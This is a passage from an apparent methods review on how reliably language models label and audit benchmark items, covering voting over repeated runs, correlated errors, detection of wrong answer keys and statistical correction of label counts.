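The more consistent a filter is, the less it can gain from voting. Voting can also make labels less accurate on hard items. If the filter is right only 40% of the time on a borderline question, a majority vote over five runs is right 32% of the time.

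Consistency has also been a poor guide to correctness. In the tweet study, the median kappa was 0.91 between identical runs but only 0.54 between the models' labels and the human majority. The models' stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a label would recur than of whether people agreed with it.

Deng and colleagues ran their grader ten times per answer and accepted a grade only if enough runs agreed. The strictest threshold, in effect, required all ten to agree. It raised accuracy on the two-way scale from 77.4% to 81.1% but cut the share of answers graded from 98.2% to 85.6%. So all ten runs agreed on the wrong grade for about 16% of all answers. About half of the grades removed by the threshold had been correct. On the five-way scale, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.1%, but only 54% of answers got a grade.

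Spreading the votes over differently worded prompts works better than repeating one prompt, if wording causes more variation than chance does. Suppose wording adds a variance of 0.010 to a question's label (counted as 0 or 1), and chance adds 0.005 per run. With *k* prompts run *m* times each, the error variance of the average label is 0.010/*k* + 0.005/(*km*). Five runs of one prompt give 0.011, and one run of each of five prompts gives 0.003 for the same money. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends the same kind of calculation for deciding how many items and raters an evaluation needs.

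Liu found that a vote over 10 prompts raised average accuracy by about 9% on the six-way task and cut the standard deviation by 90%. Part of the drop in standard deviation comes from overlap, because two random sets of 10 from the same 20 prompts share five on average. Overlap doesn't inflate the accuracy gain, though that gain may be smaller for prompts with a full rubric. Voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes under every wording.

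### A statistical model for correlated runs

In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025, revised 2026) propose a way to estimate a filter's error rates from its repeated labels, using few or no human labels. Their method is a *latent class model*, which treats each item's true label as hidden and infers it from the visible labels.

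In the older version of such models, every item that doesn't belong to the category has the same chance ε₀ of getting the label in any run, and every item that does belong has chance 1 − ε₁. Each run is an independent draw with that chance. If we run the filter ten times per item and count how often it assigns the label "cyber", we should see one cluster of low counts and one of high counts. The positions of the clusters then give the two error rates, and their sizes give the prevalence.

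Real runs are not separate coin tosses, because some items are confusing every time. Zhang and Martinez therefore let each item have its own chance of getting the label, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1) whose average is ε₀ or 1 − ε₁. This adds one number to estimate, ρ, the correlation between two labels of the same item. If ρ is 0, we are back to coin tosses, and if it is 1, every run repeats the last. *N* correlated runs carry as much information as

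*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ρ = 0.8, ten runs are worth 1.22 independent runs, and no number of runs is worth more than 1/ρ = 1.25.

They measured ρ with seven open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models judged 250 answers to reasoning questions ten times each under three prompts, at temperature 0.7. The task was grading rather than labelling, but it also involves a repeated yes-no decision. On the main set of 150 answers, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten runs were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent runs. Runs of larger models were no less correlated than runs of small ones. A simulation with 250 items then showed how this correlation affects voting.

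| Correlation ρ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run is right | 86.3% | 86.5% | 86.4% | 86.2% | 86.5% |
| Vote of ten is right | 99.6% | 92.7% | 88.5% | 86.7% | 86.5% |

In the range they measured, ten times the cost buys about two percentage points at best.

The new model is clearly better than the coin-toss version, but it is hard to recommend as a substitute for human labels. The coin-toss version's 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate, ε₀, never contained the true value in 42 tests. The new model's intervals did in 90% of tests on the main set, but they were 53 percentage points wide on average, so a typical one might run from 5% to 58%. In the simulations, where the total error rate (ε₀ + ε₁) was 0.25, the new model still underestimated it by about 0.10 when ρ was 0.75 and by about 0.19 when ρ was 0.90. Most of the language models tested had a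 ρ above 0.7.

An item the filter always labels wrongly looks the same across repeated runs as one it always labels correctly. Zhang and Martinez prove that the error rates can't be recovered when ρ is 1, and when ρ is lower, the estimates depend on the assumed shape of the curve. Their method also needs at least five runs per item and a filter that gives the label to true members more often than to other items. If the difference between those two rates is below about 0.2, the estimates for individual items are unreliable.

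Rare categories are harder still. The lowest prevalence tested was 24%. In the running task, 90 attack questions and up to 198 others would all get "cyber" in nearly every run, so the counts would not separate them. Human labels helped more than extra runs in the tests. Revealing the true answer for 10% of items cut the average error in the estimated prevalence from 0.122 to 0.027, although it did not improve the judgement of individual items. The budget for five more runs is usually better spent on having people read marked questions.

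### Panels of different models

Different models should share fewer errors than repeated runs of one model, and their labels do differ more. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026) had three models label steps in arguments, three times each. Each model gave the same label in all three runs on 81.1% to 89.1% of items, while the three models' most frequent labels all matched on 79.2%. In the study of song lyrics, five models also agreed with each other less than repeated runs of the same model did, and the size of the gap depended on what they were labelling.

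Disagreement between models is useful because it identifies items that a person needs to read. Agreement is harder to interpret, because models trained on much the same text can share a misreading, as the study of students' questions described earlier suggested. The majority label from five models can then contradict the rubric.

A gold set shows how much two filters' errors overlap. If each filter gets 30 of 300 gold items wrong and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about three. If both are wrong on 20, the second filter adds little. The researcher can then look for a second filter that differs more from the first, such as a model trained on human labels or a set of keyword rules, even if it is less accurate on its own.

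### Keeping only labels that two classifiers share

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, used two unlike labellers, GPT-5.1 and a program with fixed rules about words and structure. They sorted the 31,592 grading criteria of a benchmark that tests whether AI models can learn from long documents. Some criteria check what an answer states, for example whether it names the right event. Others check whether it follows a rule from the document, for example by printing a prescribed warning. Both labellers processed every criterion, though the program could abstain. A criterion got a label only if both gave the same one.

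The automatic labels were 55.4% rules, 22.6% content and 22.0% "ambiguous". Three people with doctoral-level training then labelled 300 random criteria without seeing the automatic labels. Their majority agreed with the automatic label in over 90% of the cases where it was not "ambiguous".

That is a good result, but we can't tell how much the agreement rule contributed, because the paper doesn't report how often GPT-5.1 alone matched the people. Depending on what the dropped criteria were about, rules could make up anywhere from 55.4% to 77.4% of all criteria, so the main conclusion, that rules are the larger group, holds even if every dropped criterion was about content. This range doesn't account for errors in the labels that were kept.

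How much the method improves the "cyber" filter depends on how often the two classifiers make the same errors. Suppose a second filter has the same 90% recall and 98% specificity as the first.

| | One filter | Two filters, independent errors | Two filters, mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack questions that keep the label | 90 | 81 | 88 |
| Other questions that keep the label | 198 | 4 | 150 |
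| Precision | 31% | 95% | 37% |
| Disputed questions | none | 406 | 100 |
| Attack questions among the disputed | none | 18 | 4 |

If the errors are independent, people who read the 406 disputed questions would recover all but one of the attack questions, so the agreement rule almost solves the problem of the rare category. If the errors are shared, there are far fewer disputes, but 150 wrong labels remain that people won't find by reading the disputed questions.

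Dropping the disputed questions without reading them also changes what the test measures. A keyword program flags a question that mentions an exploit, but abstains on one about a login form that reveals its database. If only questions that both classifiers accept stay in the test, it will contain mostly obvious attack questions. These may well be easier, which would raise every model's score.

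## Can language models find faulty benchmark questions?

The filters described so far sort items by what they test. Many researchers also use language models to find broken items, such as questions with a wrong answer key. This is harder because a question's subject is usually clear from its text, but a fault often isn't.

### Finding a fault can mean solving the question

One question in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, asks for a biotic (living) factor in population growth. The answer key lists the destruction of the ozone layer. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) points out that the ozone layer isn't biotic and that the right answer is another option, a sudden loss of animal food. It is easy to see that the question is about biology, but a filter can detect the error only if it can answer the question.

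A filter that lacks the relevant knowledge may also flag a sound question as faulty. Another question asks what a self-referential book by Kramer might be about. In an episode of the comedy *Seinfeld*, Kramer writes a coffee-table book about coffee tables, so people who have seen the episode can answer "coffee table". To anyone else, the question seems to have no answer. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* classifies it as underspecified, but one could also call it a fair question about television.

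For coding tasks, the filter may have to run programs, because some faults are not visible in the task description alone. Each task has a description and a set of hidden tests that a solution must pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another task, the description covers one bug, but the tests check fixes for three.

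A model's failure on an item doesn't prove that the item is faulty, because the model may be wrong or the grader may have rejected a correct answer. According to *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), such rejections happen mainly with graders that follow fixed rules, which may not recognise a formula written in an equivalent form.

### An audit of 731 coding tasks

In February 2026, OpenAI reported on 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. In July it published an audit of that benchmark and withdrew the recommendation.

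OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents with access to each program ran tests, inspected files and investigated why models had failed. They repeated this several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task.

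| | Tasks | Share of all tasks | Share of flagged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the filter | 286 | 39% | 100% |
| Broken, according to the agents and researcher | 200 | 27.4% | 70% |
| Broken, according to the engineers | 249 | 34.1% | 87% |
| Not flagged | 445 | 61% | |

The filter's precision was therefore between 70% and 87%, depending on which review we trust, which is high for such a difficult judgement. The reviews also agreed fairly well on what was wrong, with a 74% overlap on the fault categories the agents had identified. The engineers formed their own opinion first but could consult the automated analysis before choosing a label, so fully independent reviews might have agreed less.

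The filter's recall is unknown, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that it did not flag. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, but this assumes that the filter missed almost nothing. If the filter found 80% of the tasks that engineers would call broken, the true number would be about 311, or 43% of the benchmark. Reviewing 150 random unflagged tasks would have removed much of this uncertainty. If none of them had been broken, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 2% of the 445, or nine missed tasks.

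Some kinds of fault are probably missed more often than others. The engineers chose lax tests as the main issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review, the largest difference between the two. Lax tests let incomplete solutions pass, so there is no failure to investigate. A filter that relies partly on models' failures will therefore tend to find faults that lower scores and miss those that raise them.

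Models also pass many broken tasks. The best model on SWE-Bench Pro passed 587 tasks (80.3%). The engineers called 249 tasks broken and left 482 others, so the model must have passed at least 105 of the 249. Lax tests can explain some of these passes. Models may also have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it from their training data. In the earlier audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning included a parameter that was in the program's release notes but not in the task.

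### ADeLe's quality filter

Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-4o to remove bad items from ADeLe's original collection of 21,996. GPT-4o rated each item from 1 to 5 in response to three prompts. The first included the question and its answer key, and GPT-4o rated how accurate the key was. The other two included only the question, and GPT-4o rated its objectivity (whether qualified people would agree on the answer) and ambiguity (whether it had one clear interpretation).

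To check the ratings, a researcher with a background in computer science read 50 random items with the lowest score on each prompt.

| Problem according to GPT-4o | Researcher agreed | Researcher disagreed | Researcher was uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate key | 32% | 6% | 62% |
| Not objective | 68% | 10% | 22% |
| Ambiguous | 70% | 22% | 8% |

Zhou and colleagues then removed every item with the lowest score on any of the three, which was 16% of the collection. They consider this cleaning critical for reducing noise, and they call the result satisfactory because the cleaning removed many problematic items and only a small proportion of apparently good ones.

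The case for trusting GPT-4o's labels is reasonable for objectivity, where the researcher disagreed on only 10% of the items. It is weaker for ambiguity, where more than one in five of the checked items seemed fine. The check shows little about inaccurate keys, because the researcher agreed with GPT-4o on 16 of the 50 items, disagreed on three and couldn't decide on 31. GPT-4o could have been right on anywhere from about 32% of the items, if none of the 31 had wrong keys, to 94%, if all of them did. The researcher was a computer scientist, and the collection includes chemistry, law and olympiad mathematics, so specialists in those fields could have settled many of the 31.

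Losing some good items does little harm if they are a random selection, since thousands remained, and wrong keys make a strong model appear to fail at easy levels. But the good items removed may not be random. GPT-4o is more likely to call a correct key inaccurate when it can't solve the question itself, and it is one of the 15 models the project evaluates. If it removed hard questions that it would have failed, its ability profile is too favourable.

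A later step could have a similar effect. To exclude items that are hard to verify, Zhou and colleagues removed about 12% of the remaining items because two grading models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not both clearly accept or both clearly reject GPT-4o's answer. Together with the items that received no usable ratings, the removals reduced the collection by 27%. Publishing how each of the 15 models scored on the removed items would show whether the cleaning favoured GPT-4o.

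### When twelve models reject the same key

Many models' answers can be better evidence of a faulty question than one model's rating. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested this in a preprint of December 1, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the answer key.

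The researchers could settle 63 of the 69 questions, and the key was wrong in all 63. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. Of the other two, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option for the second. One question with a wrong key concerned an American's purchase of a Chinese-made entertainment system. The keyed answer was that both net exports and GDP would fall, but all 12 models correctly answered that GDP would stay the same. The purchase adds to consumption exactly what the import subtracts from net exports.

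So precision was at least 91%, even if all six unsettled keys are correct. Recall was much lower. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues had earlier identified many errors in MMLU, including in 57% of the virology questions they analysed. MMLU-Redux, the experts' corrected version, had changed 85 of the keys that Yue and Vance compared. The 12 models unanimously rejected only 34 of those 85, so requiring unanimity missed 60% of the known errors. But it also revealed 29 errors that the earlier work had not covered.

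Requiring unanimity is likely to miss errors, since a single model that matches the wrong key prevents a flag. A model may match it by chance or because it saw the key during training. A looser rule, such as 10 of 12 models, would probably find more errors, but some of its flags would be wrong.

The near-perfect precision probably also depends on MMLU being easy for 2026 models. When 12 models that usually answer such questions correctly all reject a key, a wrong key is the most likely explanation. On harder questions, the models may all make the same mistake. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 models on four medical benchmarks, and all 12 missed 107 questions. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same wrong option. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 (61%) and found no fault with the key for the other 42.

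All the models may also fail a question whose answer key is correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) went back to the original exams to check statistics questions that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys. The other questions were difficult, needed an image or referred to another question that the models had not received. An auditor should therefore check for missing images and context before concluding that the benchmark is wrong.

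### Patterns in many models' scores

Statistical methods like Land's, described at the start, look for suspicious items in a table of which models got which items right. On a sound item, strong models should do better than weak ones. If the key is wrong, strong models will usually miss it, while weak models will sometimes match it by chance. Suppose six models have these overall scores:

| Item | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | Correlation with overall score |
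|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, correct key | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | 0.88 |
| Wrong key | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | −0.62 |
| Wrong key that nobody matches | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | none |

The second item stands out because its correlation is negative. The third has no correlation because every model got the same result, so the method can't distinguish it from a very hard question. The method also can't detect a faulty item that every model gets "right".

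Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, give this idea a mathematical basis. If a model's total score contains everything the benchmark reveals about its ability, they show that the chance of a correct answer must be

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *z*)),

where θ is the model's ability and *z* is the item's difficulty. This is the Rasch model, long used in educational testing. The chance rises with ability on every item, so results on any two items should be positively correlated, and so should an item's results and the total score. Truong and colleagues use three signals: the correlation with the total, the average correlation with other items, and a version that compares an item's links to the others with what chance would produce. Items with unusually low or negative values go to experts.

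Truong and colleagues tested the three signals on 997 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 88 of which people had already marked as invalid. The signals found invalid questions faster than simpler measures, such as how much the models' results varied. Invalid questions became rarer further down the list, and each signal missed some of them. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged items that experts inspected had evident flaws. They also had a language model review flagged items first and write a short justification, so that the experts only had to check its reasoning.

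The method assumes that a benchmark measures one ability, but many measure several. *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026 by the nonprofit research institute Ai2, estimates how strongly each question depends on different abilities. Ai2 fitted it to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. BenchMIRT had no information about what each benchmark was for, and it found two main abilities, which Ai2 identifies as general reasoning and safety.

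An odd pattern of results does not always mean that an item is faulty. WMDP tests dangerous knowledge, and in Ai2's version a model scores well by refusing or failing to provide it, so models with stronger general reasoning tend to score lower. If someone pooled WMDP with reasoning benchmarks and applied the one-ability method, many WMDP questions could look faulty when they are not. The same could happen within one benchmark. WildJailbreak mixes harmful requests, which models should refuse, with harmless ones, which they should answer. A model that refuses too readily will do well on the harmful requests and badly on the harmless ones.

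BenchMIRT is therefore more useful for learning what an item measures than for finding wrong answer keys. It showed, for example, that BBQ, a test of social bias, depends much more on general reasoning than on safety. Ai2 notes that such findings don't necessarily mean a benchmark is flawed. A researcher could first use BenchMIRT to separate the abilities, then look for odd patterns among items that measure the same one.

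Land's method lets each item have its own upper limit on how often very strong language models match the answer key. It compares a version of its statistical model in which the strongest language models always match the key with one in which they never do, and flags the item as suspect if the second fits better. Of the top 200 items on Land's list, 95% had wrong keys. Ranking items only by how many of the ten best models' answers differed from the key gave 91.5%, so this disagreement accounts for most of the method's success.

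The reference labels behind these percentages and the earlier 81% figure also come from models. Land had GPT-5.4 combine several strong models' judgements of each key. The figures show that strong models, when asked directly, tend to reject the keys that don't match their own test answers. These results would be more convincing if experts had checked a random sample of the labels. Yue and Vance's study, in which people judged the disputed keys, is better evidence that when strong models disagree with a key, the key is often wrong.

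### Does removing flagged items make a benchmark easier?

All these methods rely on questions that models get wrong or flag as unclear, so they may remove sound questions along with faulty ones. Suppose 10 of the 100 attack questions have wrong answer keys. A filter removes all 10, but also removes eight sound questions that it can't answer. Models A and B each answer 70 of the 90 sound questions correctly. Model A, which resembles the filter, misses all eight of the sound questions that were removed, while B misses only two.

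| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the 90 sound questions | 70/90 = 78% | 70/90 = 78% |
| Score on the 82 questions left after filtering | 70/82 = 85% | 64/82 = 78% |

A's seven-point lead comes only from the filter. If B had also missed all eight, both scores would be too high, but the ranking would be correct.

Tang and Qu (2026) provide the best direct measurement in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*. They used grammar tests in which each item is a pair of sentences, and a model gets a point if it gives the intended sentence a higher probability. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs, and 12 native speakers had judged each of 1,693 Quebec French pairs, so Tang and Qu could check whether people supported the benchmark's answer.

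Seven filters were built from Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna. Some chose the better sentence of a pair, and others rated each sentence separately. On the English pairs, the filters that chose a sentence agreed with the human majority about 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But they flagged only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose intended answer people rejected, while a single person flagged 47%. As with the rare categories described earlier, the high overall agreement did not show how many faulty pairs the filters missed.

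Tang and Qu then tested 10 small open models, looking only at pairs whose intended answer most people supported. In their main filter, Gemini rated each sentence. The models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on the pairs this filter flagged than on those it accepted. Accuracy was also lower on flagged pairs in all 70 combinations of model and filter. In one French pair, 92% of people preferred *copinages* to the English loanword *plugs*, but six of the seven filters flagged the pair and only two of the 10 models got it right.

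Tang and Qu tested whether the flagged pairs were simply hard for everyone by looking at pairs that one person had flagged but most others supported. The tested models were 13.7 points less accurate on these pairs, so general difficulty explains a good part of the gap. But the gap was larger than 13.7 points for all seven filters, which suggests that the filters and the tested models shared some errors that people did not make.

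Removing the pairs that the main filter flagged raised the models' scores by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random changed almost nothing. Some of that rise is legitimate, because models also do badly on faulty items, which should be removed, so human filtering is a fairer comparison. On the French pairs, every model scored higher after the Gemini filter than after human filtering, by an average of 3.4 points. The Gemini filter had removed 426 French pairs, only 85 of which people had rejected. On the English pairs, and on Dutch ones that Tang and Qu tested later, the average score was practically the same with either filter.

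Rankings barely changed, with at most two of 45 pairs of models swapping places. But all 10 tested models were open and had at most 9 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether a filter favours its own developer's models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that in other judging tasks, frontier models from different providers share many errors with each other but few with open models. A frontier model used as a filter could therefore favour frontier models over open ones. Grammar is also a special case because the right answer depends on what speakers accept, whereas in mathematics a person can check a disputed answer key by working out the problem.

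### How people who filter this way respond

*From Small to Large* tested whether removing suspect questions would change the model rankings. Besides the 65 suspect keys among the questions that every model missed, Claude Opus 5.5 found fault with 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. Removing all 125 left the order of the 12 models unchanged. The paper points out that questions all models miss lower every score equally. That is true for those 12 models, but another model might answer some of these questions correctly, and removing them would hide its advantage.

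*ChemExplain* (2026) compares models' ratings of the quality of 600 chemistry questions with experts' ratings. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all agreed closely with the experts, with average AC2 values of 0.92 to 0.95. The paper concludes that the agreement reflects the quality criteria rather than the choice of model. This is encouraging, but AC2, like AC1, can be high even if a model misses bad questions, when such questions are rare. The paper would need to report how many of the questions rejected by experts each model also rejected to rule this out.

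*Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-language model, describes an audit that first collects every question that at least one strong model misses. Three frontier models then review each question. Because the first step uses several models, a faulty question can still be caught if one of them happens to guess the keyed answer. In one benchmark of 15,675 questions, the audit removed 935, almost half of which had a wrong answer key. The report states that the audit can't find faults in questions for which all the selected models give the keyed answer. As in OpenAI's audit, the faults that raise scores are therefore the most likely to remain.

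Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged items to people instead of deleting them. Researchers who can't do this can keep the disputed items and report results with and without them. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026) used only undisputed items for its main results but still ran every model on the disputed ones. Large open models lost 3.4 points in Swedish on both the undisputed and the disputed items, so leaving out the disputed ones had little effect on that finding.

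A security expert can read all 100 attack questions, so a filter is hardly necessary for them. The expert should answer each question before seeing the key or any model's assessment, and can then use the problems the models flag as a second check. For the full collection of 10,000, experts can use the filter to decide which questions to read first, but they should also read a random sample of those it accepts. That sample should include some questions that every model gets right, because neither searching for failures nor correlating results on each question with overall scores will find faults in them.

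## What do label errors do to the conclusions?

Researchers usually use labels to produce one of three results: a count of the items in a category, a model's score on those items, or a comparison between models or benchmarks. As an example of a count, the "cyber" filter with 90% recall and 98% specificity marks 288 of the 10,000 questions, 198 of them wrongly. A paper that reported this count would give the share of attack questions as 2.88%, when the true share is 1%.

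### How wrong labels can reverse a ranking

Suppose the 198 wrongly included questions are mostly about defence and easier than the attack questions. Two models take the resulting test.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 attack questions | 45 right (50%) | 54 right (60%) |
| 198 other questions | 180 right (91%) | 162 right (82%) |
| All 288 questions | 225 right (78%) | 216 right (75%) |

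Model B does better on the questions about attacks, but model A gets the higher overall score. That score is an average of the first two rows, weighted by the filter's precision. At 31% precision, more than two-thirds of the weight goes to questions that aren't about attacks. The score would rank these two models correctly if precision were above about 48%. If the other questions had been equally easy for both models, B would have come first, but its 10-point lead on the attack questions would have shrunk to 3 points overall.

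The extra questions also make the score look more certain. The usual 95% margin of error is about 10 points on 90 questions and 5 points on 288. Model A's published result would be 78% ± 5, a range that excludes its true score of 50%.

Comparisons between benchmarks can mislead when a filter makes more mistakes on some than on others. Suppose the 10,000 questions come from two benchmarks of 5,000, each with 50 attack questions, and the first also has nearly all the defence questions. The filter finds 45 attack questions in each. But of the 198 questions it wrongly marks as attack questions, 190 are in the first benchmark, so it marks 235 questions there (4.7%) and 53 in the second (1.1%). The first benchmark seems to test attack knowledge more than four times as much as the second, although they test it equally.

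### The "LLM hacking" study

The best evidence on how often label errors change conclusions comes from social science. Baumann and colleagues use "LLM hacking" to mean any wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model or prompt, intended or not. They used 18 models to produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Each hypothesis was about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, for example whether British Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with human labels and again with each set of model labels.

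GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. They missed 32% of the differences that the human labels did show, and reversed the direction of another 4%. The average of the first figure and the sum of the other two gives the overall risk of 31% mentioned at the start. That is the risk for the best models on a balanced mix of true and false hypotheses, so it doesn't mean that 31% of published findings are wrong. (One table in the paper gives 27%, apparently left over from an earlier version.)

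For the smallest models, the risk was 50%, hardly better than the 53% that random labels would give. On one task, labels with an F1 of 0.93 still had a risk of 50%. Even when the conclusion was right, the estimated size of the difference was off by at least 41% on average.

### How prompts can matter so little and so much

The study found that prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variance in risk. This seems to conflict with its finding that, for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false positive.

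The first finding is about averages, and the second is about whether any combination fails. If you throw 90 dice of different colours, colour explains none of the variation in the numbers, but at least one die will almost certainly show a six. The study had at least 90 combinations per task (18 models with five to seven prompts each), and each model produced a false positive between 26% and 33% of the time. If the combinations had erred independently, a search through them would almost always have found a false positive. They shared some errors, so the search found one 94.4% of the time, or 69.7% with only the seven best models.

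The 1% figure also understates the effect of prompts. The analysis explained only 15% of the variation in risk, and the only prompt features it included were whether the prompt had examples and whether it was detailed. The effects of rewording are therefore part of the unexplained 85%. The analysis also counted accuracy as a separate factor, so it credited accuracy with much of the benefit of a better prompt. We can conclude that adding examples or detail gives little protection by itself, but not that wording is unimportant.

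### Criticism and later studies

The blog post *Language Model Hacking* accepts that the choice of model and prompt can change a conclusion, but questions the size of the error rates. Baumann and colleagues treated human labels as correct, although a strong model may sometimes label better than a crowd worker. They had removed texts on which people disagreed, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. About half of the hypotheses came from automatic splits, for instance between texts that do and don't contain a certain word. The word itself may influence the model's label and so create a difference between the groups. The post also argues that almost any two groups differ a little, so some "false" positives may be real differences that the human labels were too few to reveal.

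*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) avoids these problems by using two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether AI had written peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots existed, so the correct share is zero. In the other, models compared two days of a person's food diary, and the second day had fewer calories in half of the cases. Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers publish their prompt and plan, then run them on the next suitable model released, since nobody can tune a prompt on a model that doesn't exist yet. Across 20 models, 73.9% of the set-ups that led to a wrong conclusion on the first task, and 72.7% on the second, no longer did so when run on the next model.

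The diary result is weak evidence, though, because chance alone could explain a figure near 70%. A set-up counted as misleading if it chose the second day at least 53% of the time on 100 pairs. A fair coin would do that 31% of the time, so a second series of tosses would miss that threshold 69% of the time. The result for peer reviews doesn't have this weakness. The proposal is also easy to apply to a benchmark filter, provided people check the new model against the gold set before they trust its labels.

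Comparing what two benchmarks contain has the same form as testing the hypotheses about manifestos, so it carries the same risk of a wrong conclusion. The percentages don't apply to benchmarks, because they depend on the tasks, the number of texts and a 5% significance threshold that many benchmark papers don't use. The risk for subset scores differs more, since a wrong label changes a ranking only if some models do better than others on the wrongly included items.

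In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studied benchmarks directly, but mostly examined models that grade answers rather than label items. On the safety benchmark AILuminate, the choice of grading models accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on computer tasks, the published intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Once Messing included the variation between the programs that run the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

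In the tweet study by Reiter and colleagues, the version of the task mattered more than the model. This result probably differs from Messing's because Messing compared only prompts with the same rubric and answer format, while Reiter and colleagues also varied how many tweets and questions shared a prompt. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance, but their share would have been 70% if the analysis had included a prompt that left out the instruction to answer with a letter.

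### Correcting a count

A researcher who knows a filter's recall and specificity can correct a count with the *Rogan–Gladen formula*, which dates from 1978 and is standard in epidemiology. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for scores from grading models. The share of items that the filter marks, *q*, consists of the true members it finds and the other items it wrongly marks:

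*q* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*),

where *p* is the prevalence, *r* the recall and *s* the specificity. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1).

In the running task, this is (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088 / 0.88, or exactly 1%.

The answer is exact only because we know the true error rates. Suppose the researcher estimates specificity from 500 gold questions outside the category, and the filter wrongly marks 10 of them. The true false positive rate could plausibly be between 1.0% and 3.6%. At 1.0%, the formula gives 211 attack questions, and at 3.6% it gives a negative number. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the result is negative whenever the observed share is below the false positive rate.

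The formula works much better for common categories. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used it in a search for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. The classifier flagged 26.1% of the add-ons, and the corrected figure was 26.5%, because missed flaws and false alarms nearly cancelled out. The error rates came from 200 checked add-ons, and uncertainty about them still adds a margin of error of about 5 percentage points in either direction.

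The formula can't correct a count of zero, because when the filter marks nothing, the result is zero or negative, however poor the filter's recall. *Catching One in Five* (2026) concludes that, without separate human labels, a count of zero from a model with poor recall puts no limit on the true rate.

The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same wherever the researcher applies them. In the example of two benchmarks, correcting with the overall specificity of 98% would change the first benchmark's figure from 4.7% to 3.1% and the second's from 1.1% to −1.1%, when both should be 1%. The false gap would widen from 3.6 to 4.1 points, because dividing by *r* + *s* − 1 magnifies any remaining errors.

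Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real grading. The denominator *r* + *s* − 1, known as Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, one grader had a *J* of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In such conditions, correcting both scores with the same error rates can confidently put the wrong model first. Fiedler advises measuring *J* separately for each model. For labels, this means measuring error rates separately for each benchmark, which researchers don't always do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured how often reviewers raise similar points. For pairs of human reviewers, it used error rates from a sample that contained no such pairs. It describes the assumption that these rates carry over as plausible but untested.

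### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

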